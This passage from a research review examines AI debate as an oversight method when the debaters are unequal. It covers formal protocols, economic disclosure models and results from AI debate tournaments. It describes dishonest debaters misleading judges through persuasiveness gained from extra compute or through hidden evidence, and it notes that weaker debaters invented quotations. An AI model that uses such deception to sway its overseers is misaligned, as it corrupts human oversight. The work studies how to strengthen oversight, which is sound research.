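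The need to query Alice is a more serious limitation when the debaters are unequal. Querying her lets Bob use any ability she has, but that condition no longer holds if a developer pairs a high-compute prover with a low-compute critic. A commenter on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice were a much stronger or very different model, he expected her to find arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. The protocol needs what he called a "B knows what A knows" invariant.

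The proof also fixes Alice's strategy first and then builds a Bob to counter it, so a change in her strategy may require a new Bob. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. Even then, the guarantee covers only Bob's average result across many questions, so Alice may still get away with lies on some of them.

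The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to build him. Each correction compares his estimates with the true answers, which nobody could compute in a reasonable time, so training would have to find such a Bob by other means.

### The sampling protocol

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that covers the same class of stable arguments and requires much less of the critic. Bob no longer estimates anything, and he doesn't need to query Alice's strategy. He only has to understand how the sub-claims combine to support the conclusion:

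1. Alice states an answer, splits the question into q sub-claims and says which are true. Everyone has agreed on a rule for combining them, such as a majority vote, and her answers must support her conclusion under that rule.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity is above the limit ρ, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion. Alice must defend her answer to it in the same way.
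4. After d levels of splitting, the judge checks the last sub-claim. If Alice's answer is right, she wins, and if not, Bob wins.

For example, an AI system has written a social science paper and claims that one of the paper's statistical assumptions is justified. By the agreed rule, this is true if most of the published papers in the field are correct and support the assumption. Alice lists two-thirds of them as doing so. If the assumption isn't justified, at most half of the papers are correct and support it, so she must have wrongly listed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper from her list at random, without reading any of them, he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking one that she wrongly listed.

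If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single mistake would overturn the majority. Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking the paper she got wrong, so he objects that her argument is too sensitive to a single mistake, and she loses.

The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the corrected definition of stability. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The measure, ρ, is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. If Bob uses weights with that total and picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false.

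If 66 of 99 papers support the assumption, at least 17 of them must be wrong to overturn the majority. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 3.9. If the conclusion also depended on one experiment, he would give that experiment a weight of 1, because an error there would overturn the conclusion by itself. The total would rise to 4.9, so he would check the experiment about 20% of the time. The table shows how sensitivity varies for several arguments with 99 sub-claims.

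| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority needed, all 99 papers support it | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |
| Majority needed, 66 support it | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| Majority needed, 55 support it | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| Majority needed, 50 support it | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 sub-claims must be true | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

The last column matters when each sub-claim is itself split, because Bob has to pick a false sub-claim at every level to reach an error that the judge can see. His chance of doing so in one debate is at least 1 in ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that bound is 1 in 64. The full argument would have 99³ = 970,299 sub-claims at the bottom level.

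A critic that wins only 1 run in 64 can still expose a false claim over repeated runs. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every run, so a single loss is enough to reject her claim. After about 190 runs, Bob would have a 95% chance of exposing a false claim. In each run, the judge answers one question and Alice gives at most 297 answers, 99 at each level.

This reasoning leaves little room for honest mistakes. Suppose Alice is defending a true claim, but she or the judge gets the final sub-claim wrong in 1% of runs. Over 190 runs, she would have about an 85% chance of losing at least once. Allowing her a few losses would help, but it would then take many more runs to distinguish her 1% loss rate from a liar's, which could be as low as 1.6%.

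### Dominant strategies and what each side must be able to do

In the sampling protocol, following the rules honestly is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does. Bob can use the same procedure against every prover. Even if Alice has unlimited compute and knows exactly how he chooses, she can't predict his random draws, and the weights guarantee his chance of success against any pattern of lies. This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas in prover-estimator debate it holds only on average.

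A large debater gap in the dishonest prover's favour therefore does no harm here, as long as Bob can do his own part. A short program could do that part for simple rules such as majority voting. For a complicated rule with 99 sub-claims, writing out the calculation in full could mean considering up to 2⁹⁹ sets of errors, so in practice the combining rule has to be simple. Someone also has to confirm that the sub-claims settle the question under the agreed rule, which Li and colleagues assume people can do easily.

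The prover, Alice, has a harder task than the critic, Bob. She needs to know the right answer to every sub-claim Bob might pick and find a robust argument at every level. If she can't, she loses even when her claim is true and Bob is much weaker than she is. A less capable honest prover is more likely to fail this way, so a capability gap between the debaters can still cause the protocol to reject true claims.

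No protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Li and colleagues proved a general limit, which the previous section applied to an argument of a million steps. If an argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels and a checker asks m questions about the bottom-level sub-claims, the checker's probability of accepting the argument can be at most m/ρ^d higher when the argument is true than when it is false. When ρ^d = 64, the checker needs at least 58 questions to be right 95% of the time in both cases. The sampling protocol uses 190 runs, about three times as many.

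The proof depends on the probability that the critic asks about each sub-claim. If the argument is sensitive, there must be a set of errors that would overturn the conclusion but that the critic will probably miss. A dishonest prover can make those errors. The bound doesn't depend on compute, so a critic with unlimited compute would need to ask just as many questions.

The bound assumes that the answer to one bottom-level question gives no information about the others, and it doesn't apply to a critic with other clues about where the errors are. Li and colleagues suggest that future protocols might use Bob's own abilities, since he may be able to solve many of the same problems as Alice. They doubt that complexity theory's stronger methods, which work when the checker can examine the code that produces the answers, could apply to human judgement.

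### Whether debaters can learn these strategies

Training may never find a good strategy, even if one exists. Lechner and colleagues study debaters that have to learn what the judge accepts. Their results don't apply directly to either of the two protocols above, but they identify ways that training could fail.

One problem is how to reward the critic. In one of the paper's examples, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and the prover can support its answer with either of two arguments. The first settles the question, but after the second, the judge accepts whatever answer the critic gives. A prover that has learned to give the right answer with the first argument wins every round, so in the worst case every critic loses every time. By that standard, a critic that always agrees with the prover is as good as any other. But there is a one in four chance that the prover starts with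 the wrong answer and the second argument. This critic then lets the prover win every round, so the prover never learns.

Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses the critic could have avoided. A critic trained to minimise these losses always objects, and the prover then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before settling on the right answer. This distinction could matter a great deal for an overmatched critic, because a critic that loses nearly every debate has little reason to keep looking for errors if it is judged on its raw win rate.

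The finding that opposing debaters may never learn, even with this better objective, is weaker than it sounds. In the example, the judge's first verdict reveals the answer to one question. On other questions, the prover can't avoid losing half the time in the worst case. A prover that ignores the first verdict and keeps guessing therefore still counts as optimal by the worst-case standard, although it is wrong half the time. A prover that remembered the verdict would make at most one mistake. The example shows that optimal play in this sense doesn't guarantee learning, but a model trained in practice would probably use the verdict.

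The results on unreliable judges are more worrying. Suppose the debaters would make at most D mistakes while learning from a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues constructed cases in which k wrong verdicts lead to roughly k × D mistakes, even when the debaters cooperate. If D is 20, 10 wrong verdicts could cause about 200 mistakes. In these cases, only one of many possible arguments reveals the truth, and the judge wrongly rejects it the first k times, so the debaters have to keep retrying arguments that have already failed.

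In the sampling protocol, only Alice has to be trained, because Bob's procedure is known in advance. Her training signal may be weak, however, since a false claim might lose only 1 run in 64. In prover-estimator debate, both sides have to learn. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as prover and estimator and found no consistent improvement in either role, though it lists small models and shallow debates among the likely causes.

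## Models and laboratory tests of debate with unequal evidence

Doubly-efficient debate offers no guarantee when one debater holds a document that its opponent cannot see. Economists have studied this situation since the 1980s, using models of lawsuits, lobbying and sales called disclosure games. Each side can show or withhold evidence but cannot forge it. These models leave out computing power, so the debaters can differ only in what evidence they have, how hard it is for them to find or present it, and what they know about the judge.

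### Why silence can be informative

Suppose a client accuses a contractor of repairing a bridge carelessly. Both sides have an inspection report that would settle the matter, but the judge has never seen it. Whichever side the report favors will show it to the judge, so the judge learns the truth even though each side would hide a report that hurt its case.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examined when this reasoning holds. Its condition for full disclosure, as Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, is that some party wants the truth known, whatever it is. A zero-sum debate meets this condition, because any fact that would change the verdict helps one side. But that side must also know the fact and be able to prove it.

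A shrewd judge can sometimes reach the right decision after hearing from only one party. Suppose the report grades the repair from 1 to 10, and everyone knows the contractor has it. A contractor with a 10 will show it. The judge can then infer that a silent contractor has at most a 9, so a contractor with a 9 will show it too, and the same reasoning continues down the scale. Economists call this unravelling. It requires a judge who knows what evidence exists and what the contractor wants, and who assumes the worst about silence. Milgrom and Roberts found that having two parties with sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even remove the need for the judge to have this knowledge and skepticism.

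If only the contractor has the report and the judge knows this, a shrewd judge still learns the grade, but a naive one may not. If the judge doesn't know who has the report, even a shrewd judge may not learn it. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, point out that unravelling does not follow when the parties may lack some of the evidence and may be unequally informed. Che and Severinov (2017), in *Disclosure and Legal Advice*, attribute the failure to a lack of common knowledge about who has which evidence. A silent party may be hiding something or may have nothing to show, so a contractor with a bad report can pass for one who never received it.

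### A rule that measures how much evidence each side holds

Many disputes involve dozens of pieces of evidence, and even the wrong side can find a few that help it. Heckett and Conitzer asked how a judge with time to check only a few items could tell which side has more evidence. They model evidence as the set of arguments each debater can make, which depends on the true state of the world. Both debaters choose an argument at the same time. The judge commits in advance to a rule that gives each debater's chance of winning for every possible pair of arguments.

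In the main example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 increases, 32 point one way and 8 the other, but the politician doesn't know which way the majority points. Two economists argue opposite sides, and each submits four examples for the politician to verify. Both can easily find four genuine examples, so the politician can't tell who is right just from the fact that they did.

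However, the politician can learn something from which four examples each economist chooses. One solution is to rank every set of four examples at random, separately for each economist, and publish the ranking. The economist who submits the higher-ranked set wins. This works like a lottery in which every set of four is a ticket. An economist with 32 examples has 35,960 tickets and one with 8 has 70, so the wrong side, which has 8 examples, wins 70 times in 36,030, or about 0.2% of the time.

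Asking for four examples at once makes the rule much more accurate. If each economist submitted only one example, the wrong side would win 8 times in 40, or 20% of the time.

This rule works even if neither economist knows what the other has, because the best choice is always the highest-ranked set available. If each knows what the other has, the politician can do better by marking sets at random, each with a probability of about 0.45%. A marked set beats an unmarked one. For every pair of marked sets, the politician tosses a coin in advance to decide which wins, and publishes the results.

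The economist with 8 examples has 0.3 marked sets on average, and usually none. The economist with 32 examples has about 162, and almost certainly at least one that beats anything the opponent can submit. But to pick it, the economist has to know the opponent's marked sets. Heckett and Conitzer show that this method can reduce the error to at most 0.0035%, about 55 times lower than with the ranking.

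The advantage of knowing the opponent's evidence grows as the evidence becomes more lopsided. Suppose the correct side always has at least r times as many moves as the wrong side. If the debaters know each other's evidence, the smallest possible error falls faster than one divided by any power of r. If they don't, the ranking rule keeps the error at or below 1/(r + 1), and Heckett and Conitzer constructed cases where no rule can get it below 1/(2r).

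Private evidence also creates an exception to the rule that giving the honest debater more resources does no harm. Suppose the dishonest debater holds rock, paper or scissors, and the honest debater always holds the one item that beats it. The judge can apply the usual rules of the game and never make a mistake. Now suppose the honest debater holds all three items. Its evidence no longer reveals which item its opponent has, so it has to guess, and no rule can reduce the judge's error below one in six.

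### When one side has found only part of its evidence

Heckett and Conitzer assume that both economists know every historical example. Their ranking formula can also be applied when one economist has searched less thoroughly, though they do not work through such a case. The table gives the correct side's chance of winning when it has found only some of its 32 examples and the wrong side has found all 8 of its own.

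| Examples the correct side has found | Each side submits one | Each side submits two | Each side submits four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 80% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 16 | 67% | 81% | 96% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 33% | 18% | 1.4% |

Under this rule, the verdict depends on how much evidence each side has found, not how much exists. If each side submits four examples, the correct side still wins 96% of the time when it has found only half of its examples. If it has found only 4, it can form just one set of four against the opponent's 70, and it almost always loses even though the facts favour it by four to one. Requiring larger sets makes a correct verdict more likely if both sides have searched well, but less likely if the correct side has found less than its opponent.

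Marking sets does not solve the problem. With the same 0.45% chance of marking, a correct side with only 4 examples would win about 37% of the time, mostly when neither side has a marked set and the judge tosses a coin.

A judge who knows about the unequal search can do much better. Suppose the judge knows that one of the economists has found every example on their side, which is 32 if they are right and 8 if they are wrong. The judge can then ask that economist for nine genuine examples. The economist can produce nine if and only if they are right, so it doesn't matter what the other economist has found.

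In practice, the judge would rarely know the two totals so exactly. Designing an ideal rule is also difficult, because even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Random rankings avoid the search for an ideal rule, but they treat all verified examples as equally good. An opponent with 20 weak documents would have 20 times as many chances as a debater with a single decisive one.

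### Putting the burden on the better-informed side

Asking only the better-informed economist for nine examples puts the burden of proof on that economist, who loses if they don't produce enough evidence. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) modelled an arbitrator who sets compensation using whatever a plaintiff and defendant choose to submit. The arbitrator is unsure how well informed either party is. Shin derived a simple decision rule for the arbitrator and showed how it should change as the parties' information changes.

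In the bridge dispute, suppose the report is equally likely to clear the contractor or to find fault. The contractor has an 80% chance of having a copy and the client has a 20% chance, independently of each other. Each side shows the report only if it helps its case.

If the report clears the contractor, it stays hidden 20% of the time, when the contractor has no copy. If it finds fault, it stays hidden 80% of the time, when the client has no copy. So when neither side shows the report, it is four times as likely to find fault as to clear the contractor. The judge's overall error rate depends on what they do in that situation:

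| If nobody shows the report, the judge | Wrong verdicts overall |
|---|---|
| rules against the contractor, who is better informed | 10% |
| tosses a coin | 25% |
| rules against the client, who is less informed | 40% |

If both sides had a 50% chance of having the report, the judge would be wrong 25% of the time whatever they did. In this example, unequal access therefore leads to better verdicts than equal access with the same average, as long as the judge knows which side is better informed. A judge who gets this backwards is wrong 40% of the time.

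The right burden of proof also depends on what the judge already knows. Let p be the probability that the report clears the contractor, a the probability that the contractor has it, and b the probability that the client has it. If neither side shows the report, the odds that it finds fault are (1 − p)(1 − b) to p(1 − a). If 90% of such repairs are sound and access is still 80% and 20%, those odds are 0.08 to 0.18, so a judge who wants to be accurate should rule for the contractor even though the contractor hasn't shown the report.

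Demougin and Fluet obtained a similar result for negligence cases. In their model, a patient and a physician can both produce a basic file, but each may or may not have access to a second one. To give physicians the strongest incentive to take care, the court starts from even odds, ignoring how common negligence is, and asks whether the evidence makes negligence more likely than not. When the second file could change the outcome, the burden tends to fall on whichever side is more likely to have it.

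Their numerical example shows that a modest gap in access can change who wins. In one case, the basic file slightly favours the physician, with odds of negligence of about 0.9 to 1. If the two sides have equal access to the second file and neither produces it, the physician wins. But if the physician has an 80% chance of having it and the patient has a 60% chance, the physician's silence raises the odds to about 1.2 to 1, and the patient wins. In another case, the basic file puts the odds of negligence at 1.7 to 1, which favours the patient. If the patient now has the 80% chance, the odds fall to about 0.95 to 1 when neither side produces the second file, and the physician wins.

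A bad rule can be self-reinforcing when the second file is costly to produce. If physicians expect to win when nobody produces it, they have no reason to produce it even when it would clear them. The court can then no longer treat their silence as a sign of negligence, so it has good grounds to keep ruling in their favour. Demougin and Fluet show that a court can avoid this outcome by announcing during the case who will lose if no more evidence arrives. A fixed rule about who bears the burden of proof can also work, though it may suit some cases poorly.

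*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares adversarial procedures, in which the parties present evidence to a passive arbitrator, with inquisitorial ones, in which the arbitrator investigates. Shin found the adversarial procedure strictly better even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can draw conclusions from what the parties fail to show. In the bridge dispute, an arbitrator with a 50% chance of finding the report would be wrong 25% of the time. If the arbitrator instead hears from two parties with 80% and 20% chances of finding it, and places the burden of proof correctly, the error rate falls to 10%.

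### When one side knows the judge better

The same kind of reasoning can cancel out an advantage in knowing the judge. In Che and Severinov's model, lawyers know how legally strong the judge considers a case, while parties without lawyers do not, so a lawyer can tell exactly which evidence would help. But if advice is free and lawyers disclose all favourable evidence, this knowledge never changes the verdict.

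This is because the judge follows the same rule when neither side shows any evidence, whether or not the parties have lawyers. A party without a lawyer makes only mistakes that don't change the outcome. They may hold back favourable evidence when they would have won anyway, or reveal damaging evidence when they would have lost anyway.

Che and Severinov found two exceptions. A lawyer with a reputation for leaving out redundant evidence can make the client's silence look less suspicious. When lawyers are expensive, hiring one can also be a signal, because parties with no evidence hire lawyers to avoid suspicion, while some with moderately bad evidence disclose it instead of paying. In both cases, legal advice changes how the judge interprets silence. The judge in the model always reasons correctly about what each side would disclose, so a debater has no biases to exploit.

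### When evidence is costly to find or present

In the work described so far, each side either has the evidence or doesn't. In practice, how much evidence a side has depends on how much searching its resources allow. In 1996, Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi, two economists who study litigation, began modelling this with parties that pay to produce evidence and present it selectively.

A simple model shows how unequal search costs can affect a debate. Suppose 75% of the records in an archive favour the correct side and the rest favour the wrong side. Each side shows the judge only records that favour it, and its chance of winning equals its share of all the records shown. To find three useful records, the correct side must read four on average and the wrong side 12. If reading a record costs both sides the same and each spends the amount that maximises its expected gain, the correct side shows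 three times as many records and wins 75% of the time. Its chance of winning then matches its share of the archive, even though both sides were selective. But if the wrong side can read records at a third of the cost, finding a useful record costs both sides the same, and each wins half the time.

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares two ways of estimating the truth from costly evidence. The adversarial court looks at the difference between the two sides' most favourable pieces of evidence, while the inquisitorial court takes the average of a sample. They found that neither method is always better, because the parties are better informed but the inquisitor is neutral.

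The outcome of the adversarial method depends heavily on how much each side searches for evidence. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and studies of it give results spread evenly between −50 and +50. If each side reads nine studies and presents the best one for its case, the results will average +40 and −40, which cancel out. If the treatment's opponents can read only one study while its supporters still read nine, the opponents' result will average 0, and a judge who takes the midpoint will conclude on average that the treatment has an effect of +20. The judge could correct for this if told how many studies each side had read, but can't work that out from the two studies presented.

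Presenting evidence can be expensive too. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2016) models two parties who both know the correct award but must pay to prove it. Suppose the correct award is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and proving it costs the defendant 10 and the plaintiff 30. If the judge awarded 50 whenever nobody offered proof, the defendant would offer it only if the correct award was below 40, and the plaintiff only if it was above 80. Silence would then mean the correct award was between 40 and 80, with an average of 60, so the judge should award 60. The same reasoning applies at 60 and keeps raising the award until it reaches 90.

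At that point, the defendant proves the correct award whenever it is below 80, and the plaintiff never has to pay for proof. The judge's award is never wrong by more than 10, whereas it could be wrong by as much as 30 if proof cost both sides 30. As in the bridge dispute, the judge can benefit from one side's advantage by making that side responsible for the proof, but only if the judge knows about the advantage.

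Another option is to limit what the stronger side can do. *Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems* (Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler, 2025) compares out-of-court settlements under the two systems. The adversarial system leads to better settlements when the parties are evenly matched. Once one party has more than a moderate advantage in costs or resources, the inquisitorial system does better, because its judge can limit the bias in what that party presents. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) also finds that an inquisitorial system may be preferable, because the state controls all spending on investigation, whereas in an adversarial system that spending depends mainly on personal wealth.

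### Unequal evidence in the laboratory

The economist Michael Block, the legal scholar Jeffrey Parker and colleagues compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in a laboratory experiment published in 2000. In each dispute, one party deserved to win ("Mr. Right"), the other deserved to lose ("Mr. Wrong"), and a referee decided the outcome. In the adversarial version, the parties had complete control over uncovering and presenting the facts, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the investigation, and the parties served only as witnesses with an interest in the result.

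The experimenters also varied what the parties knew at the start. In one condition, only Mr. Wrong knew the fact that discredited his case. In the other, Mr. Wrong knew it and Mr. Right had a clue about what it was.

When only Mr. Wrong knew the key fact, the inquisitorial procedure uncovered more of the truth and led to more accurate decisions than the adversarial one. The adversarial procedure did better on both counts when Mr. Right had some idea of what to look for, even without the evidence itself. An honest debater with less evidence may therefore be able to expose a dishonest one if it knows roughly what its opponent is hiding.

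However, questioning an opponent does not always help. In the model in Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, each side can cross-examine the other to persuade the court that its opponent has withheld something relevant. They found that without appropriate safeguards, this makes the court's decisions worse.

The experiment also tested whether people draw the conclusions from silence that the models predict. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, looked at disputes where the decisive fact never came out. Shin's theory predicts that adversarial referees will do well in these cases, because they can infer something from what each side fails to show. The referees did not reason this way. In a later analysis, Block and Parker (2004) found that inquisitorial referees were more accurate in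 such cases.

Adversarial referees were also more inclined to split the disputed money equally. In the bridge dispute, splitting the money whenever nobody showed the report would send an average of 25% of it to the wrong party, compared with 10% if the judge always ruled against the silent contractor. An equal split rewards a well-informed party for hiding evidence, though it may feel fair to a referee who has learned nothing.

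This is a serious problem for using the burden of proof to correct for unequal evidence, since the models rely on judges who interpret silence correctly. It doesn't rule the approach out, because a judge doesn't need to work out the probabilities to follow a written instruction about who loses if nobody produces evidence. The experiment tested only what referees inferred for themselves, so it doesn't show how well they would follow such an instruction.

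Experimenters know who should win a laboratory dispute, while researchers using court statistics rarely do. But experiments in which students argue over one hidden fact can't show how professional advocates or trained AI debaters would behave. A debater trained over thousands of debates could learn which omissions a particular judge tends to overlook, while a student has only a few rounds to learn this.

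The models are limited in a different way, because they assume that nobody can fabricate evidence and that the judge understands whatever they see. A real debater can quote a genuine document out of context or describe it misleadingly, and an opponent without access to the document may be unable to object. The models also assume that the judge knows how likely each side is to have the evidence. A court may only be able to guess at this, but a developer who runs both debaters can record which files each one received and tell the judge.

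## Experiments with AI debaters of unequal skill or compute

Researchers have run many debates between AI models, but nearly always between two copies of the same model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observed in 2025 that in much of the experimental work, the debaters differed only in who spoke first. The main exceptions are two tournaments from 2024 that matched strong debaters against weak ones, though all the models were far weaker than today's. Both teams wanted to rank the debaters. Neither set out to measure what happens when the stronger side argues for the wrong answer, but one team published enough results for a partial answer.

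### Buying persuasiveness with compute

In their tournament, Khan and colleagues varied how unequal the debaters were. The questions were again about stories that only the debaters had read, in this case science fiction, and GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Each debate lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument.

The 20 debaters were versions of four models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Many versions used best-of-N sampling, in which the debater wrote N arguments and a separate copy of GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive. That copy read each argument alongside a stock reply from the opponent and estimated how likely it would be to choose the debater's answer. A best-of-16 debater therefore uses about 16 times as much computation to write each argument as a best-of-1 debater built on the same model. Other versions revised their drafts in response to the most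 helpful of several critiques.

Each match covered 291 questions, and the debaters swapped sides so that each argued for both the correct and the incorrect answer. GPT-3.5 with 16 samples beat GPT-3.5 with one sample in 77% of debates. The benefit shrank as the number of samples and the quality of the model rose:

- Four samples beat one in 62% of debates for GPT-3.5 and 60% for Claude 2.1.
- Sixteen samples beat four in 56% of debates for Claude 2.1 and 53% for GPT-4-Turbo.
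- GPT-4-Turbo did no better with 32 samples than with 16.

Some of this benefit may come from choosing arguments that suit the particular judge, because the same model chose the arguments and judged the debates. With 16 samples against its opponent's one, GPT-3.5 won 77% of debates under the original judge, 73% when Claude 2.1 judged the same transcripts, and 64% when GPT-3.5 judged them, though GPT-3.5 was also worse at telling good debaters from bad ones.

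### What an Elo rating predicts

Khan and colleagues ranked the debaters by Elo rating, a skill score that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win this share of their debates:

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Two debaters with equal ratings should each win 50% of the time. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points above should win 91%.

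Each debater also received one rating for arguing for correct answers and another for incorrect answers. The difference between the two ratings is the debater's correct-answer advantage. Debaters generally did better when arguing for the correct answer, and the advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters.

Suppose arguing for the correct answer is worth 100 points. If the debaters are equally skilled, the honest one wins 64% of the time. If the dishonest debater is 200 points stronger, the honest one is effectively 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time. The table extends the example to other gaps between the debaters.

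| Debater gap | Honest side wins if the liar is stronger | Honest side wins if it is stronger | Average if a coin flip assigns the sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 100 | 50% | 76% | 63% |
| 200 | 36% | 85% | 60% |
| 400 | 15% | 95% | 55% |

When the opponent is stronger, the honest debater is more likely to win only if the opponent's advantage is smaller than the advantage of arguing for the correct answer. On average, though, moderate gaps between debaters reduce the judge's accuracy only a little.

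These figures assume that holding the correct answer is worth 100 points however strong the debaters are. That may be wrong, since better debaters in the tournament gained more from holding it. Suppose the advantage is 100 points for the honest debater and 200 for the stronger liar, and each one's overall rating is midway between its ratings with the correct and incorrect answers. The honest debater then gains 50 points from its side and the liar loses 100. A 200-point gap in overall rating shrinks to 50, and the honest debater wins 43% of the time, compared with 36% if the advantage were 100 points for both.

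The correct-answer advantage can be larger than 100 points. In the main experiment, where both debaters were GPT-4-Turbo with 16 samples, AI judges were 76% accurate, which corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points. But extra sampling alone can create a gap that large between debaters. GPT-3.5 with 16 samples had a 77% win rate against GPT-3.5 with one sample, which corresponds to a gap of a little over 200 points.

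### When the stronger debater argued for the wrong answer

Khan and colleagues published win rates for all 40 matches, but each rate averages the debates in which a debater had the correct answer with those in which it had the incorrect one. The averages still limit what the two separate rates could be. GPT-3.5 with 16 samples won 77.4% of its debates against the one-sample version. Even if it won every debate in which it had the correct answer, it must have won at least 54.8% of those in which it had the incorrect one, because the average of 100% and 54.8% is 77.4%.

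The same reasoning gives the highest accuracy the judge could have had. The table shows that maximum for this match and the three most lopsided ones, all with GPT-4-Turbo as judge.

| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Stronger debater's win rate | Its lowest possible win rate with the wrong answer | Judge's highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, 16 critiques | GPT-3.5, 1 sample | 86.5% | 73% | 64% |
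| GPT-4-Turbo, 4 samples and 8 critiques | GPT-3.5, 2 samples | 82.9% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 32 samples | GPT-3.5, 8 samples | 81.9% | 64% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5, 16 samples | GPT-3.5, 1 sample | 77.4% | 55% | 73% |

In all four matches, the judge was wrong more often than right when the stronger debater argued for the wrong answer. The judge's actual error rate in these debates was probably higher, because the stronger debater probably didn't win every debate in which it had the correct answer. For example, if the correct-answer advantage in the last match was 100 points, the 16-sample debater won about 87% of the time with the correct answer and 68% with the wrong one, and the judge was right in only about 60% of all debates.

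These matches are the most direct evidence that a gap between debaters can reverse an AI judge's verdict, and the last one shows that a difference in compute alone can do it. But they all used one reading task, and the losing debater in each was a version of GPT-3.5, which often argued badly. Weaker debaters in the tournament were more likely to invent quotations, and the judge had instructions to trust only quotations that a program had checked against the story.

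Human judges also erred when the honest debater argued poorly. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of debates that people had judged wrongly, all between evenly matched GPT-4-Turbo debaters. In 67%, the honest debater chose its evidence poorly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, it did not respond adequately to its opponent. A less capable honest debater would presumably make both mistakes more often.

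### Why stronger debaters can also make judges more accurate

The best-known finding of Khan and colleagues is that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. But they measured accuracy only in debates between copies of the same model, so both sides improved together. This varied the debaters' advantage over the judge but kept them equal to each other.

In consultancy, the effect reversed, and judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Optimising consultants for persuasiveness helped them more when they argued for the wrong answer. Extra persuasiveness therefore seems to make judges more accurate when both sides have it and less accurate when only one does.

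Later studies have the same limitation. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, a 2025 study that evolved better debating strategies, also measured judge accuracy only in debates between identical copies. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training a model to win debates against itself raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to be more persuasive brought no such gain. Neither result shows what would happen if a developer trained only one of the two debaters.

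Elo ratings from AI judges may not predict how debaters affect human judges, so a gap that is large by those ratings could make little difference to people's accuracy, or the reverse. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates in which each of two weaker debaters argued against a copy of itself. AI judges had rated Claude 2.1 with four samples 139 points above GPT-3.5 with 16, but people were about equally accurate on both sets of debates. They were less accurate with either debater than with GPT-4-Turbo.

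### Tasks where the judge sees the same material

In the reading task, the judge learns about the story only from the debaters. A strong debater may have less influence when the judge can examine the problem directly. Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks in 2024. The judge could not see the article in three of them and had the same material as the debaters in the other six.

The main experiments varied the capability gap between the debaters and the judge. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before judges ranging from the small model Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate gave it little or no advantage over answering the question alone.

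A smaller part of the study varied how unequal the debaters were. Five debaters debated each other: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of which chose the best of four arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 of these debates. The researchers then fitted Elo ratings, treating each debater as two players, one for each side.

All five debaters did better when arguing for the correct answer. Their ratings were closer together on text tasks where the judge saw everything than on tasks where the article was hidden from the judge. On the tasks where the judge saw everything, the advantage of arguing for the correct answer also did not clearly grow with skill. Choosing the best of four arguments raised a debater's rating but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. These results suggest that a gap between debaters matters less when the judge can check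 their claims.

The evidence for this is limited. The debaters made only opening arguments, so a stronger debater could not rebut its opponent's case. The results are also ratings fitted across many opponents, which do not show how judges ruled when a particular strong debater argued for the wrong answer against a particular weak one. The ratings cannot be compared directly with those of Khan and colleagues, because the formula divides by 500 instead of 400, so a 100-point lead means winning 61% of debates instead of 64%.

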